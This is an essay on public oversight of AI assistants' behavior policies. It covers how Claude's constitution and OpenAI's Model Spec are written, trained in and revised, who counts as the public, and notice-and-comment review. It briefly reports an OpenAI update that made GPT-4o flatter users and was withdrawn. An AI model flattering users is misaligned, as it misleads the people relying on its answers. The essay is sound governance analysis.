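# Continuing public oversight of how deployed AI models behave

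## How the behavior of a deployed AI model is set and changed

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a conversation. The model's developer is the organization that trains it, which is OpenAI for ChatGPT and Anthropic for Claude. A deployer is an organization that offers a model to users, such as the developer itself or a bank that rents access to a model for its customer service. A behavior policy is a set of rules that a developer writes for how its models should act, and a model specification is a behavior policy that the public can read. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called Claude's constitution.

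Developers keep revising AI models and the rules for their behavior after release. Standing oversight means that a body or procedure continues through those revisions and can reopen earlier decisions. The body could be a panel of citizens chosen by lottery, an independent official who investigates complaints, or a public agency. Most of this oversight exists only as proposals, small pilots, or practices in other fields that would have to be adapted to AI models. The system it would oversee already exists and is more complicated than a list of rules.

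### One rule, from the page to the screen

One example is how an assistant should discuss contested politics, a subject people often raise. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports, from a one-week analysis of 250,000 conversations, that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer app, touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for.

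The rule begins as a paragraph of prose. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask that Claude by default (that is, unless told otherwise) give balanced information on political questions, avoid volunteering political opinions, make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and choose neutral words over loaded ones. They also ask that it try to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Applying this condition requires someone to judge whether consensus exists on, for example, the safety of nuclear power or the effects of rent control. The paragraph leaves that judgment open, and training later settles much of it, example by example.

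In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026), a lead author of Claude's constitution who was speaking for himself, ranks the document's use in creating and grading training data above its use as instructions to the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude models use the text to write practice conversations, write answers that fit it, and rank possible answers. Suppose the practice question is whether a country should raise its minimum wage. A model drafts several answers, and a grader using the text ranks an answer that sets out both sides above one that campaigns for a side. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make balanced answers more likely.

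Anthropic also uses character training, which rewards the model for answers that more closely match a list of written traits. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) includes several of these traits, such as answering so that nobody could identify the speaker as conservative or liberal. The company regularly revises the traits. Training therefore uses a second text, more detailed than the constitution, from which Anthropic has published only examples.

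Training gives a model tendencies, and nobody can open the finished model and edit a sentence that controls what it says about politics. Developers may also release a model before they publish the rules used to train it. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes how a user, Richard Weiss, got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of its own values in late 2025. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. Anthropic officially published the constitution in January 2026, after people had been using the model for some weeks.

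Before each launch, Anthropic gives the model matched requests from opposing political sides and compares the depth and quality of the answers. Two models current in April 2026 scored 95% and 96%, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). These are good scores on the company's own measure, but Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

The next layer is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer or deployer puts before a conversation and can change without retraining the model. In November 2025 Anthropic added its rules on political even-handedness to the system prompt of Claude.ai. Anthropic says this method is fallible but can make a substantial difference to the answers.

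Other deployers write their own system prompts and may drop the even-handedness rule. Askell and colleagues list balanced perspectives on controversial topics among the defaults that a deployer may switch off, for instance in an app for debate practice. Businesses that use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface need not follow the even-handedness standard, as long as they keep to the company's usage policy. Without anyone breaking a rule, two people can therefore ask the same model the same question about the minimum wage, and one can get a survey of the arguments while the other gets a one-sided speech.

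Finally, product features shape what users experience as "Claude", though they are not part of the constitution. When a Claude.ai user asks about voter registration or polling places, the app displays a banner that points to an outside source, which for the 2026 US midterms was the nonpartisan service TurboVote. Web search may bring in recent news that was not in the model's training data. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly describes the Spec as covering the model, and leaves memory, users' custom instructions and monitoring to other documents and systems.

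### What moves after release

A deployed model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a dated public log, lists changes at nearly every layer that shapes a model's behavior. In October 2025 the company updated GPT-5 Instant, which was already in use, to respond better to people in distress. On January 22, 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by rewriting the system prompt. When it retired the GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, users' existing conversations with them continued automatically on newer models.

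Some changes happen by accident. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at two of its settings, because users seemed to prefer faster replies, and unintentionally shortened it at a third. It restored the third setting on February 4. OpenAI took more than three weeks to correct its own unintended change, so an outside body that reads only the model specification would be unlikely to notice one.

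Developers can also technically restore an earlier version of a model, at least while it is still available, though who may demand this is a separate question. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, when automated monitoring showed a rise in flagged content. That spring, it had also withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users.

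The political rule shows how outside pressure may influence a model's behavior policy. Fortune (2025) described Anthropic's rewritten system prompt as part of a wider push for neutrality. Some months earlier, in July 2025, a US executive order set ideological neutrality terms for the AI models that federal agencies buy. Anthropic's announcement does not mention the order, so any causal link is an inference. Still, a large customer that can refuse to buy has more leverage over a behavior policy than an ordinary user does.

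### Who can change the text

Anyone on OpenAI's staff may comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and a group from research, product, safety, policy, legal and other departments approves the final version. Dozens of people have contributed text. OpenAI says most updates come from public feedback, problems that staff find in testing, changes in safety policy, and new products or abilities. In its account, OpenAI does not say who sits in the approving group or what happens when members disagree, but it reports that people can often reach real consensus once they write the tradeoffs down precisely.

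OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec zero to three months ahead of its current models, so those models may not yet follow every rule in it. The public can send comments, and pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some edits by the time of OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), but OpenAI's staff decide what to change.

The text has changed since OpenAI described this procedure in March 2026. An update on August 18, 2026 clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, removed guidance written for older models, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. It was the fourth update listed in the release notes in less than a year.

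Anthropic's procedure is more personal. Askell wrote most of the January 2026 constitution, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of it. The acknowledgements thank dozens of colleagues, several Claude models that commented on drafts, and sixteen named outside commenters, including the Catholic bishop Paul Tighe and the internet-law scholar Jonathan Zittrain. Anthropic has since announced that another of the sixteen, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, would join the company as chief global affairs officer. The public did not vote on the document. Anthropic expects to continue consulting experts in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields, and promises to keep the current version online. In late November 2026, the opening of the live page, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, had almost the same wording as in January.

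Both companies may take advice from outsiders but leave the decisions to insiders. In *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*, Frazier (2026) sees a legitimacy problem in this, because a national constitution typically draws its authority from the consent of the governed or from a founding democratic act, whereas Claude's has only its designers behind it. A more practical criticism had appeared by August in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, which Frazier (2026) wrote with a working group of scholars and practitioners. It observes that democracies have developed ways to contest decisions of this weight, but that no such process exists for these documents. The article does credit the documents with being readable by laypeople and amendable by developers. Public oversight depends on both features, since a public body could not review a hidden text or get an unalterable one changed.

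### Two exercises from 2023

Both companies had by then asked the public for input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals online. The organizers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on it to compare with one trained on the company's own constitution. Anthropic did not replace its constitution with the public's, but it included one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, in the constitution it used for Claude 3 in March 2024.

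That constitution was a list of standalone principles whose original version dated from May 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026). In January 2026 Anthropic dropped the list format and published the present document. Anthropic had no duty to consult the thousand Americans again, and the exercise had produced a dataset and a research result but no standing body to consult.

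OpenAI's exercise, a grant program called Democratic Inputs to AI, paid ten teams $100,000 each to build and test ways for the public to deliberate about how AI systems should behave. The teams produced prototypes, none of which controlled how a model behaved. In January 2024 the company reported on the results and announced a team, Collective Alignment, to continue the work. The work had a longer-lasting effect than the Anthropic experiment, since OpenAI credits a collective alignment process with some of the Model Spec changes of September 2025. But the company still chooses when to consult the public, what to ask about, and which answers to adopt.

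Under standing oversight, somebody outside the developer's chain of command can reopen the question of a model's values whenever the text describing them changes, or when the model changes but the text does not. A one-time exercise ends when its organizers publish, even if it is large, representative and well run, and even if its result reaches a commercial model, as the disability principle did. By this test, neither 2023 exercise was standing oversight, and OpenAI's later work comes closer but still falls short.

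### Renewable consent, and what it takes

The argument for renewable consent is that people approve a rule for the models and uses they know of, and these change. After someone approves a rule about political talk, the developer rewrites the text, a new model applies the old wording differently, a chatbot becomes an agent that drafts ministers' briefings, and the rule comes to cover millions of people who never had a say in it. An old approval gradually stops applying to anything in use. Thomas Jefferson, as Frazier recalls, thought a review of the US Constitution every 19 years would suffice, but model specifications can change several times in a single year. Some dissatisfied users can withdraw consent by switching to a competitor, but a patient whose clinic uses the model cannot, and a cancelled subscription does not tell the developer which rule was at fault. A better objection to renewable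 consent is that people cannot rely on rules that are always open to challenge, and OpenAI itself wants the Spec to evolve without becoming "an unstable moving target". This seems a good reason to limit how often, and on what grounds, a body reopens a rule, but not a reason to treat one approval as permanent.

To reopen a rule in practice, an overseeing body needs capacity, access and authority.

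Capacity means people, money and skill. For the political rule, a small technical staff could do part of the work cheaply by repeating Anthropic's 2025 test after each change. The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with a model as the grader, and the company published the dataset and grading instructions. Working out with members of the public what "balanced" should mean, and revisiting the question when their views change, would require considerably more capacity.

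Access means information about what changed, when, why, and with what effect. An overseer of the political rule would want dated system prompts, the full list of traits, and test results from before and after each revision. Anthropic publishes the system prompt for Claude.ai. Other deployers may keep theirs confidential, and the constitution requires only that Claude not deny that one exists.

Authority means the power to cause a change. It can be as weak as a right to a published reply or as strong as a veto. In April 2026 Anthropic was working with the Collective Intelligence Project and two think tanks to review how its models handle free expression, including political conversation. These groups bring skill and presumably get some information, but Anthropic describes their role as giving feedback and input, which it can decline. Frazier asks what could give any process the right to bind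 a private developer. The constitution partly answers this. When Anthropic, deployers and users disagree about safety, Askell and colleagues leave the final decision to Anthropic's official decision-making, and they count government regulation among the legitimate outside influences on it. Under those terms, a public body's decision would bind the company if the company had agreed to this or a law required it.

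## Who counts as the public of a global AI assistant

Before a company can agree to follow a public body's decisions, someone has to decide whom that body represents. A school board represents the people of its district, but no such boundary defines ChatGPT's public. The political theorist Hélène Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. About seven of every eight people in the world were still not users, but many of them are affected by decisions that users make with its help.

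### Five possible publics

Users are the easiest public to find because most of them have accounts, and a body representing them could choose its members by lottery among account holders. This would leave out people who have never used the app and people who quit because they disliked how it behaved, whose views an overseer might particularly want. It would also miss people who talk to the model through another business, such as a bank, without knowing which model it is. And because the AI company holds the list of accounts, the body would depend on that company for its own membership.

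A wider definition of the public includes everyone the assistant affects. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) surveys several proposals that would let all these people, whether affected directly or indirectly, determine the rules an AI must follow. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* uses a similar definition, counting people outside a firm as public stakeholders if they are affected by its products, depend on them, or have an interest in their deployment. A tenant whose landlord drafts an eviction notice with the assistant would qualify. In principle this excludes hardly anyone, but nobody keeps a register of such people, so organizers would have to issue an open call or give seats to groups such as tenants' unions and patients' groups. People without an organization would probably go unheard.

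One advantage of defining the public as citizens of the developer's country is that they elect the legislature that can bind the company. For OpenAI and Anthropic, these citizens are Americans, about 4% of humanity, and a body drawn from them would resemble a large jury. Anthropic in effect chose this public for its 2023 exercise by inviting only Americans. But such a public may make decisions that harm people outside it. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) imagines a US government that wants to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. It can hold them over Nevada, where the fallout would harm Americans, or near the border, where the wind would carry it into Mexico. Americans choose the border in a referendum. If citizenship alone determines who should have a say, nothing is wrong with that vote. An American panel that decided how a model should discuss Mexican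 elections would also exclude Mexicans from a decision that affects them, though the stakes would be smaller.

One could instead include the citizens of every country where the developer offers the model. The body would then be a kind of federation, with national panels or delegates from each country. It would exclude residents who are not citizens, as well as everyone in countries where the company does no business, even though text written with the model still reaches them. The developer could also remove a country's critics from the body by withdrawing from that country.

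Finally, the public could be all of humanity, with seats on the oversight body filled by a worldwide lottery. This includes everyone now alive, though it still leaves out future generations. It gives a nurse who works with the assistant all day the same chance of a seat as someone who will never encounter it.

### Why a vote cannot settle it

If OpenAI held a vote on whether non-users belong to its public, it would first have to decide whether non-users could vote. Putting that question to a vote would again require deciding who could take part, and so on without end. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, or the problem of the *demos*, the people who govern themselves in a democracy. Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers had almost totally neglected it (quoted in Arrhenius). In a later book, he called it the problem of inclusion and asked who has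 a rightful claim to be in the demos (quoted by the political theorist Sarah Song). Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democracy cannot solve the problem, because a group must be defined before it can use any method to make decisions.

Most answers appeal either to the effects of a decision or to the power behind it. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, defends the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The obvious version is circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who takes part. Goodin therefore includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda, which is nearly everybody alive. He adds that including the few others does no harm, because people with no interest at stake will vote at random and leave the result unchanged.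 He concludes that there should be a single worldwide electorate for everything, though he grants that this may be politically impossible, and even undesirable while people's sympathy for strangers is so limited. He considers having guardians speak for future generations, who cannot vote. Owen, in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012), instead defends a version limited to those whom a decision actually affects.

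In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) defines coercion as putting one person under another's will, either by removing options through force or by threatening a penalty. He argues that democracy requires those who coerce people to justify it to them, through institutions in which those people can actually take part. Even good laws from an enlightened autocrat would fail this test. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so a state owes both groups a say in them. Abizadeh infers that the demos has no fixed boundary in principle, and he takes this to dissolve Whelan's problem, since the duty to justify coercion extends to everyone coerced.

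Abizadeh points out that the two principles lead to equally strong conclusions about border controls, but for an AI assistant they lead to different ones. Suppose Anthropic considered dropping the default that Claude does not volunteer political opinions. The change would affect users, who would hear the opinions, and non-users who live under the governments those users help elect. It would also affect foreigners whose visas or export earnings depend on these governments. On Goodin's version, then, the public is all of humanity. But his assurance that including people with no stake does no harm looks doubtful here, because someone who has never used Claude may still have firm views on what it should say about abortion and would not vote at random.

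By Abizadeh's definition, in contrast, Anthropic coerces almost nobody with this rule, since a user who dislikes Claude's answer can close the window without penalty. On a strict reading, the assistant would therefore have no public to which its developer owes a justification. When an asylum office uses the model to summarize applicants' files, however, the state is coercing people, many of them foreigners, and the way the model describes a disputed conflict may influence who gets protection. The state is the first to owe the applicants a justification, but it can hardly give one without knowing the developer's rules. The principle thus identifies the people who cannot opt out, and a panel could reserve seats for them. It is still too narrow to use alone. Arrhenius rejects a related test, which lets only the people bound by a law help make it, because it would give Danes no say over the safety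 of a Swedish nuclear plant just across the water from Copenhagen.

Dahl and Whelan both object that the all-affected principle would need a new electorate for every decision. Arrhenius replies that the principle is an ideal for judging institutions, much as a utilitarian may judge a tax by its effect on happiness without calculating happiness at every purchase. A panel of 100 could then be more or less democratic depending on how well it approximates the influence that affected people ought to have. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, would weight each vote by how much the decision affects the voter's interests.

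*The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Erman and Furendal, 2025) argues that the choice between the principles depends on why one values democracy. If democracy exists to protect people's interests, the public should be defined mainly by who is affected. If it exists so that people are not ruled by others, the public should be defined mainly by who is coerced. Song doubts that either principle can be the sole or primary basis for setting the public's boundary, and offers democratic reasons for setting it at the territory of the modern state. A state has courts and a legislature that can compel a company, and no worldwide public has these. It therefore seems reasonable to set different requirements for different bodies. A body that only advises can have a very wide membership, but one that binds a company needs a legal basis, which for now comes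 from states.

### Sharing out a hundred seats

A panel drawn from the chosen public may still leave out some of its groups. Suppose an unadjusted lottery fills a panel of 100 from the whole world. Germans make up roughly 1% of the world's population, so the chance that the panel includes none is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of exactly one is also about 37%, so nearly three panels out of four would have at most one German. With twenty groups of this size, organizers should expect about seven to be absent. A panel would need 299 members to bring the risk of missing a given group of this size below 5%.

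Organizers usually adjust the lottery with quotas, but these ensure representation only for the categories the organizers choose. A panel of 100 cannot include someone from each of nearly 200 countries, let alone a speaker of every language. Drawing new panels helps more, because over five independently drawn panels of this size, the chance that a group making up 1% of the population never gets a seat falls below 1%. This supports having a standing body that replaces its members, although a group might still be missing in the year when the panel considers a rule that matters to that group.

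Seats can also be allocated by number of users instead of population. Landemore cites only worldwide user totals, so the comparison below assumes a total of one billion users and a usage rate for each country, chosen to show how this changes the allocation. Populations are rounded.

| Country | Population | Seats by population | Assumed share using the assistant | Seats by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
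| India | 1.48 billion | 17.8 | 10% | 14.8 |
| United States | 350 million | 4.2 | 40% | 14.0 |
| Nigeria | 240 million | 2.9 | 5% | 1.2 |
| Germany | 84 million | 1.0 | 30% | 2.5 |

On these assumptions, the United States more than triples its seats and nearly matches India, which has four times as many people. Nigeria loses more than half its share. Angell and Huseby's weighting would favor allocating seats by number of users only if use is a good measure of how much a decision matters to someone, and the asylum applicant shows that it may not be. Seats allocated this way would also depend on the company's prices, so a free year's subscription in India could change the makeup of the body that oversees the company.

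### Users, paid participants and volunteers

Researchers and companies rarely choose people at random from any of these publics, and instead listen to whoever they can easily reach. In *Who is the public?*, Jessica Dai (2026) describes a workshop on public feedback for AI that she ran at the University of California, Berkeley, in August, and distinguishes three such groups.

Users leave traces of what they really do. Dai analyzed posts on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT and thinks they gave a broadly fair picture of ChatGPT's users and their concerns during the period she covered. But she calls users a very particular choice of public. Chat logs and forum posts also may not show why someone asked a question or what came of the answer.

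Researchers can ask study participants and poll respondents to explain such things, but these people answer in an artificial setting, often for little money. Dai puts typical pay for academic studies at up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and the workshop could not work out how this pay affects who signs up.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting reports from people who interact with a particular AI system and feel that something has gone wrong, and combining these reports over time. These people choose whether to report, without waiting for a researcher to recruit them. The tenant with the eviction notice would seem to be excluded, having never interacted with the system.

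These groups may disagree with one another. At the workshop, Emma Pierson showed polls in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A company that consulted its users and a legislature that consulted its citizens could both report public opinion accurately and still disagree. Some of the gap may come from unfamiliarity. Stanford's center on democracy and development (CDDRL) described a multi-country forum in which people deliberated in 166 small groups, with a separate control group for each country. The attitudes of AI users and non-users moved closer together. That is encouraging for a panel that includes both, but it also means that the panel's members may come to think differently from non-users who didn't take part.

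### Consulting the whole world

In August 2026, Landemore published the most detailed plan for a worldwide public. She advised OpenAI's 2023 grant program and now thinks it fell far short of what the company's reach could have supported. Her plan, which remains a proposal, has three tiers that run at different speeds.

In the first tier, AI companies would use their assistants to interview people around the world about what they want from AI, what it should never do, and who should govern it. Models would combine the answers into an interim draft within months, with regional and overall results. In the next tier, people would discuss that draft live online, with AI facilitators, and could replace parts of it. In the slowest tier, local and national citizens' assemblies would meet, with referendums where possible. The results would go to a global citizens' assembly, which could ratify, amend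 or discard the earlier work. Landemore compares the finished document to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce the document, but governments and campaigners could invoke it, and those who ignored it would damage their reputations.

The technology for the fast tier exists. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages within a week. Because all of them were users, the exercise shows that the method can reach many people, but not that it can represent humanity. Landemore concedes that a document built on such an unrepresentative group would have limited legitimacy. She argues in its defense that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them without throwing them out. This defense works only if the later tiers happen, and the slow ones need money and official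 standing that governments have not promised.

A more technical objection concerns the models that would combine people's answers. Landemore describes an investigation by The Economist that compared the values of 25 leading models with results from 88 countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running questionnaire about social, political and moral values. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and in some cases more secular or more individualist than those of any society on Earth. The models also tended to reduce the world's moral diversity to a narrower range. Landemore fears that if such models processed humanity's answers unchecked, the "global" result could reflect the values of one narrow cultural group.

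The comparison bears on this fear only indirectly, because it concerns the values that models themselves express, and a secular model might still summarize a religious person's answer faithfully. An organizer would need to test this before relying on it, for example by having people from several regions check the draft against a random sample of the original answers to see whether anything was lost. Landemore suggests using several models, whose disagreements might leave a record that outsiders could examine, but concedes that a few companies would still control them all. She relies mainly on the human tiers to correct the draft. They may do so, but a draft that omits a concern gives later participants little reason to raise it.

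Such a process also needs a convener. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, argue that companies can strengthen accountability and transparency but currently lack the right kind of authority to make global AI governance democratic. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly for a similar reason, so that companies do not own the process they started. A month later, Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, called for a citizens' assembly on the speed of AI development, independent of both AI companies and national governments. Companies and countries might prefer to slow down together, they argue, but each will race if it doubts the others, so they need a witness they can all trust. Evaluators engaged by the companies cannot be that witness for a rival government.

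Campaigners are meanwhile trying to build parts of the slow tier. The Citizens' Track on AI wants international AI governance to include community assemblies and global citizen deliberation. Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly, which works to bring together people from around the world to deliberate, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. In July 2026 the Citizens' Track published a white paper, along with recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. It aims to influence governments and the UN, and gives participants no power over any company's behavior policy.

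### One rule or several

Letting each region set its own defaults would ease much of the difficulty. A panel in Brazil could decide what political balance means there without needing a worldwide majority. Landemore expects real divergence, for instance between a Western emphasis on individual privacy and an emphasis on data sovereignty and development that is more common in Africa and India.

A single written rule does not produce uniform behavior. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measured what 11 models treat as the politically neutral position on 14 topics, and found that it shifts with the language of the prompt. Between the two languages that differed most, one of which was Chinese, the gap on public transport ran in the same direction in every model, but on other topics it narrowed or reversed. An overseer would therefore have to check each topic separately rather than adjust all Chinese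 answers by the same amount in the same direction. People who share a global rule may already be getting different regional versions of it without anyone having decided that they should.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses the World Values Survey to study whether naming a country in the prompt moves a model's answers toward those of people who live there. The survey is an imperfect target for deliberate regional defaults because it records what people believe, not how they want an assistant to behave. People in a mostly Catholic country may well prefer an assistant that does not preach Catholicism. The only way to find out is to ask them, and a national average of their answers would still hide minority views.

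Regional defaults also raise the boundary problem again. If Indian users got one account of the status of Kashmir and Pakistani users another, neither public would have approved what the other was reading, and people in Kashmir would get whichever version their account settings selected. Abizadeh argues that people on both sides of a border have a claim to a say in where it runs, and the same applies to the boundaries between regional defaults. Some uses also cross boundaries however they are drawn, as when a person in one country asks for help with a campaign to influence an election in another.

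A combination looks more defensible than either extreme. A short list of rules, such as a ban on deceiving voters about how to vote, would apply globally, while regional panels would be free to set tone, framing and the range of views to present. Landemore similarly calls for both global and local constitutions. Someone would still have to decide which rules should be global, and a government that dislikes one of them would have an incentive to call it a regional matter.

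## Public review of changes to a model specification

A worldwide assembly would take years to set up, but a developer could let the public comment on its next rule change much sooner by using a procedure that government agencies have long had. Under notice and comment, an agency publishes a draft rule, gives anyone a few weeks to send written comments, and answers the important ones when it issues the final rule. No AI developer appears to have adopted the whole procedure for its model specification, though OpenAI and Microsoft have each tried parts of it.

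### How agencies do it

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires notice and comment for most binding rules that federal agencies write. The agency announces its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and typically allows 30 to 60 days for comments. Anyone may comment, including companies and foreigners. The agency must publish the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Courts have read this as a duty to answer every significant comment, roughly meaning one that would justify a different rule if it were correct. The final rule may differ from the draft, but if nobody could have anticipated the change, the agency must start again with a new draft.

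An agency with sound reasons may adopt a rule even if nearly all commenters oppose it. But people harmed by the rule can sue, and a judge can strike it down if the agency ignored a serious problem that a commenter raised. The Act also lets people petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule, and an agency that refuses normally has to explain why. A petition can therefore reopen a rule years after the comment period has closed.

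If a developer copied these steps, no court would enforce them unless a law or contract gave commenters a remedy. Without one, the developer could ignore a good comment and risk only its reputation. It would still have to give written reasons before a change took effect, and journalists, customers and its own staff could check them.

### One change from draft to review

The following change is invented. A developer's specification contains this default:

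> If a user asks whom to vote for, the assistant compares the candidates neutrally and does not recommend one.

The developer proposes to add a sentence:

> If the user has stated their priorities and asks which candidate fits them best, the assistant may name the candidate whose published positions match those priorities most closely, and it lists the positions it compared.

On March 2 the developer publishes the old text with the new sentence marked, and explains that users who had said what they wanted complained that a neutral comparison didn't answer their question. It also publishes example answers. In one, a user who cares about bus fares and flood defenses asks which of three candidates for mayor suits her. Under the old rule, the assistant compares all three. Under the draft, it names one, cites that candidate's published positions on both issues, and says it compared nothing else.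 Another example shows a breach of the rule, in which a user gives only his age and religion and the assistant names a candidate anyway. Most people can judge answers like these far more easily than the wording of the rule. The developer can generate them before any training by putting the draft into a system prompt, although the trained model may behave differently.

OpenAI already does some of what this step requires. It illustrates rules in the Model Spec with short examples, usually one answer that complies and one that does not. It also posts versions of the Spec on GitHub, where anyone can compare them line by line. But in February 2025 OpenAI announced that it would no longer write a blog post for every update, so outsiders have to watch for changes themselves, and they see each change only after the company has adopted it.

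In the invented case, comments stay open for six weeks, until April 13. The app shows users a notice, since otherwise only specialists would hear of the draft. The form asks which sentence the commenter objects to and what would go wrong, and the developer posts comments as they arrive. On May 11 it publishes the final text together with its replies, including these:

| Comment | Reply | Effect on the text |
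|---|---|---|
| A town clerk writes that most candidates for local councils publish no positions, so the assistant will guess. | Accepted. In a new test, the model invented positions in several council races. | The assistant needs a source for every candidate before it names one. |
| A small party writes that the model knows more about large parties and will favor them. | Accepted in part. The developer cannot make coverage equal. | The assistant says when it found little about a candidate. |
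| A campaigner writes that a company with so many users should never name a candidate, because a slight bias could decide a close race. | Refused, because the user supplies the priorities. The developer will publish how often the assistant names each party's candidates. | None, but the figures go into the later review. |
| 40,000 people send the same message asking the developer to keep the old rule. | One reply, which repeats the answer to the campaigner. | None. |

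The final sentence reads:

> The assistant may name the candidate who best fits the user's stated priorities if the user asks and the assistant has a source for every candidate's positions. It lists the positions it compared and says where it found little about a candidate.

Comments like the clerk's justify the effort of public review. A survey of user preferences would probably have missed it, because it concerns a fact about council elections that the drafters did not know. If the developer had instead decided to recommend candidates to everyone who asked, it would have needed a new draft and a second comment period, since nobody had been able to comment on that idea.

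The developer also sets a review for December 1, four weeks after the November election. By then it has to publish its figures on the parties and the errors that users reported, and invite comments on whether to keep the new sentence. If it misses the date, the sentence lapses and the old rule returns, so the developer can't keep the new sentence indefinitely by doing nothing. However, changing the text does not change a trained model, so the developer would have to suppress the behavior through the system prompt until it could retrain.

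People with new evidence can petition for a change before December, and the developer must either open a new round or publish its reasons for refusing. For example, a newspaper could petition in September if it showed that the assistant had been attributing party platforms to candidates who reject them.

This process takes ten weeks from draft to final text. OpenAI writes its Spec up to three months ahead of its models, so some changes could go through review without delay, but others would reach users later than they do now.

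### What OpenAI asked a thousand people

OpenAI has also consulted the public before drafting any new wording. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and others in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Japan. All had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their native language.

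The researchers chose prompts on which reasonable people might disagree about the best answer, and showed these participants four possible answers to each instead of asking them to read the Model Spec. The researchers generated three of the answers to represent different realistic opinions and took the fourth from GPT-4o. Each participant worked through 5 to 20 prompts, ranked the answers, explained the ranking, scored a list of criteria the researchers had written, and added criteria of their own.

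To compare these preferences with the Spec, OpenAI built a Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) instructed to rank the same four answers by how well they followed the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, its rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time on average. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs of answers, the ranker and a typical participant put about five of the six possible pairs in the same order, and guessing would have scored 50%. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements were concentrated at the boundaries of acceptable speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

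The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it sounds. OpenAI used a model to determine what the Spec implied in each case, and had previously trained that model on data about human preferences. The model's rankings may therefore have matched participants' judgments partly because of that training. OpenAI acknowledges that the training probably influenced the ranker, and that one sentence of the Spec can support several different rankings. The figure also depends on the choice of prompts, since a set with more political questions would presumably have lowered the average.

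The team then tried two ways of turning disagreements into new wording. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and had the ranker redo its rankings under each one. It kept the changes that brought the rankings closer to participants'. One version read large batches of conversations and another read one at a time, and their proposals overlapped substantially. In the other method, a researcher read the responses as a whole and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported, contradicted or did not address each one. One researcher could not read the explanations of a million people, but this researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

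OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to do with the proposals. One adopted change, on political persuasion, was more a clarification than a new principle. According to the AI vendor OwnYourAI, which reproduced the old and new wording, the Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit a person's or group's characteristics to manipulate them. The new text allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience on the same condition, on any topic, including a particular politician or party.

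Participants also favored two larger changes that OpenAI did not make. Many wanted the model to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI kept its restriction because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, according to a summary by LLMBase. OpenAI also put off a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults. OwnYourAI lists both changes as deferred, while LLMBase describes the first as declined. This difference matters to participants because a deferral implies that OpenAI will reconsider, and a review date would have committed it to doing so.

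The refusal on political targeting shows a limit of asking people to rank single answers. A letter that persuades one voter can look harmless, but sending a different letter to each of a million voters is dangerous. OpenAI concedes that participants judged answers in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. Fuller deliberation might have changed the participants' minds or given OpenAI better reasons to change its position.

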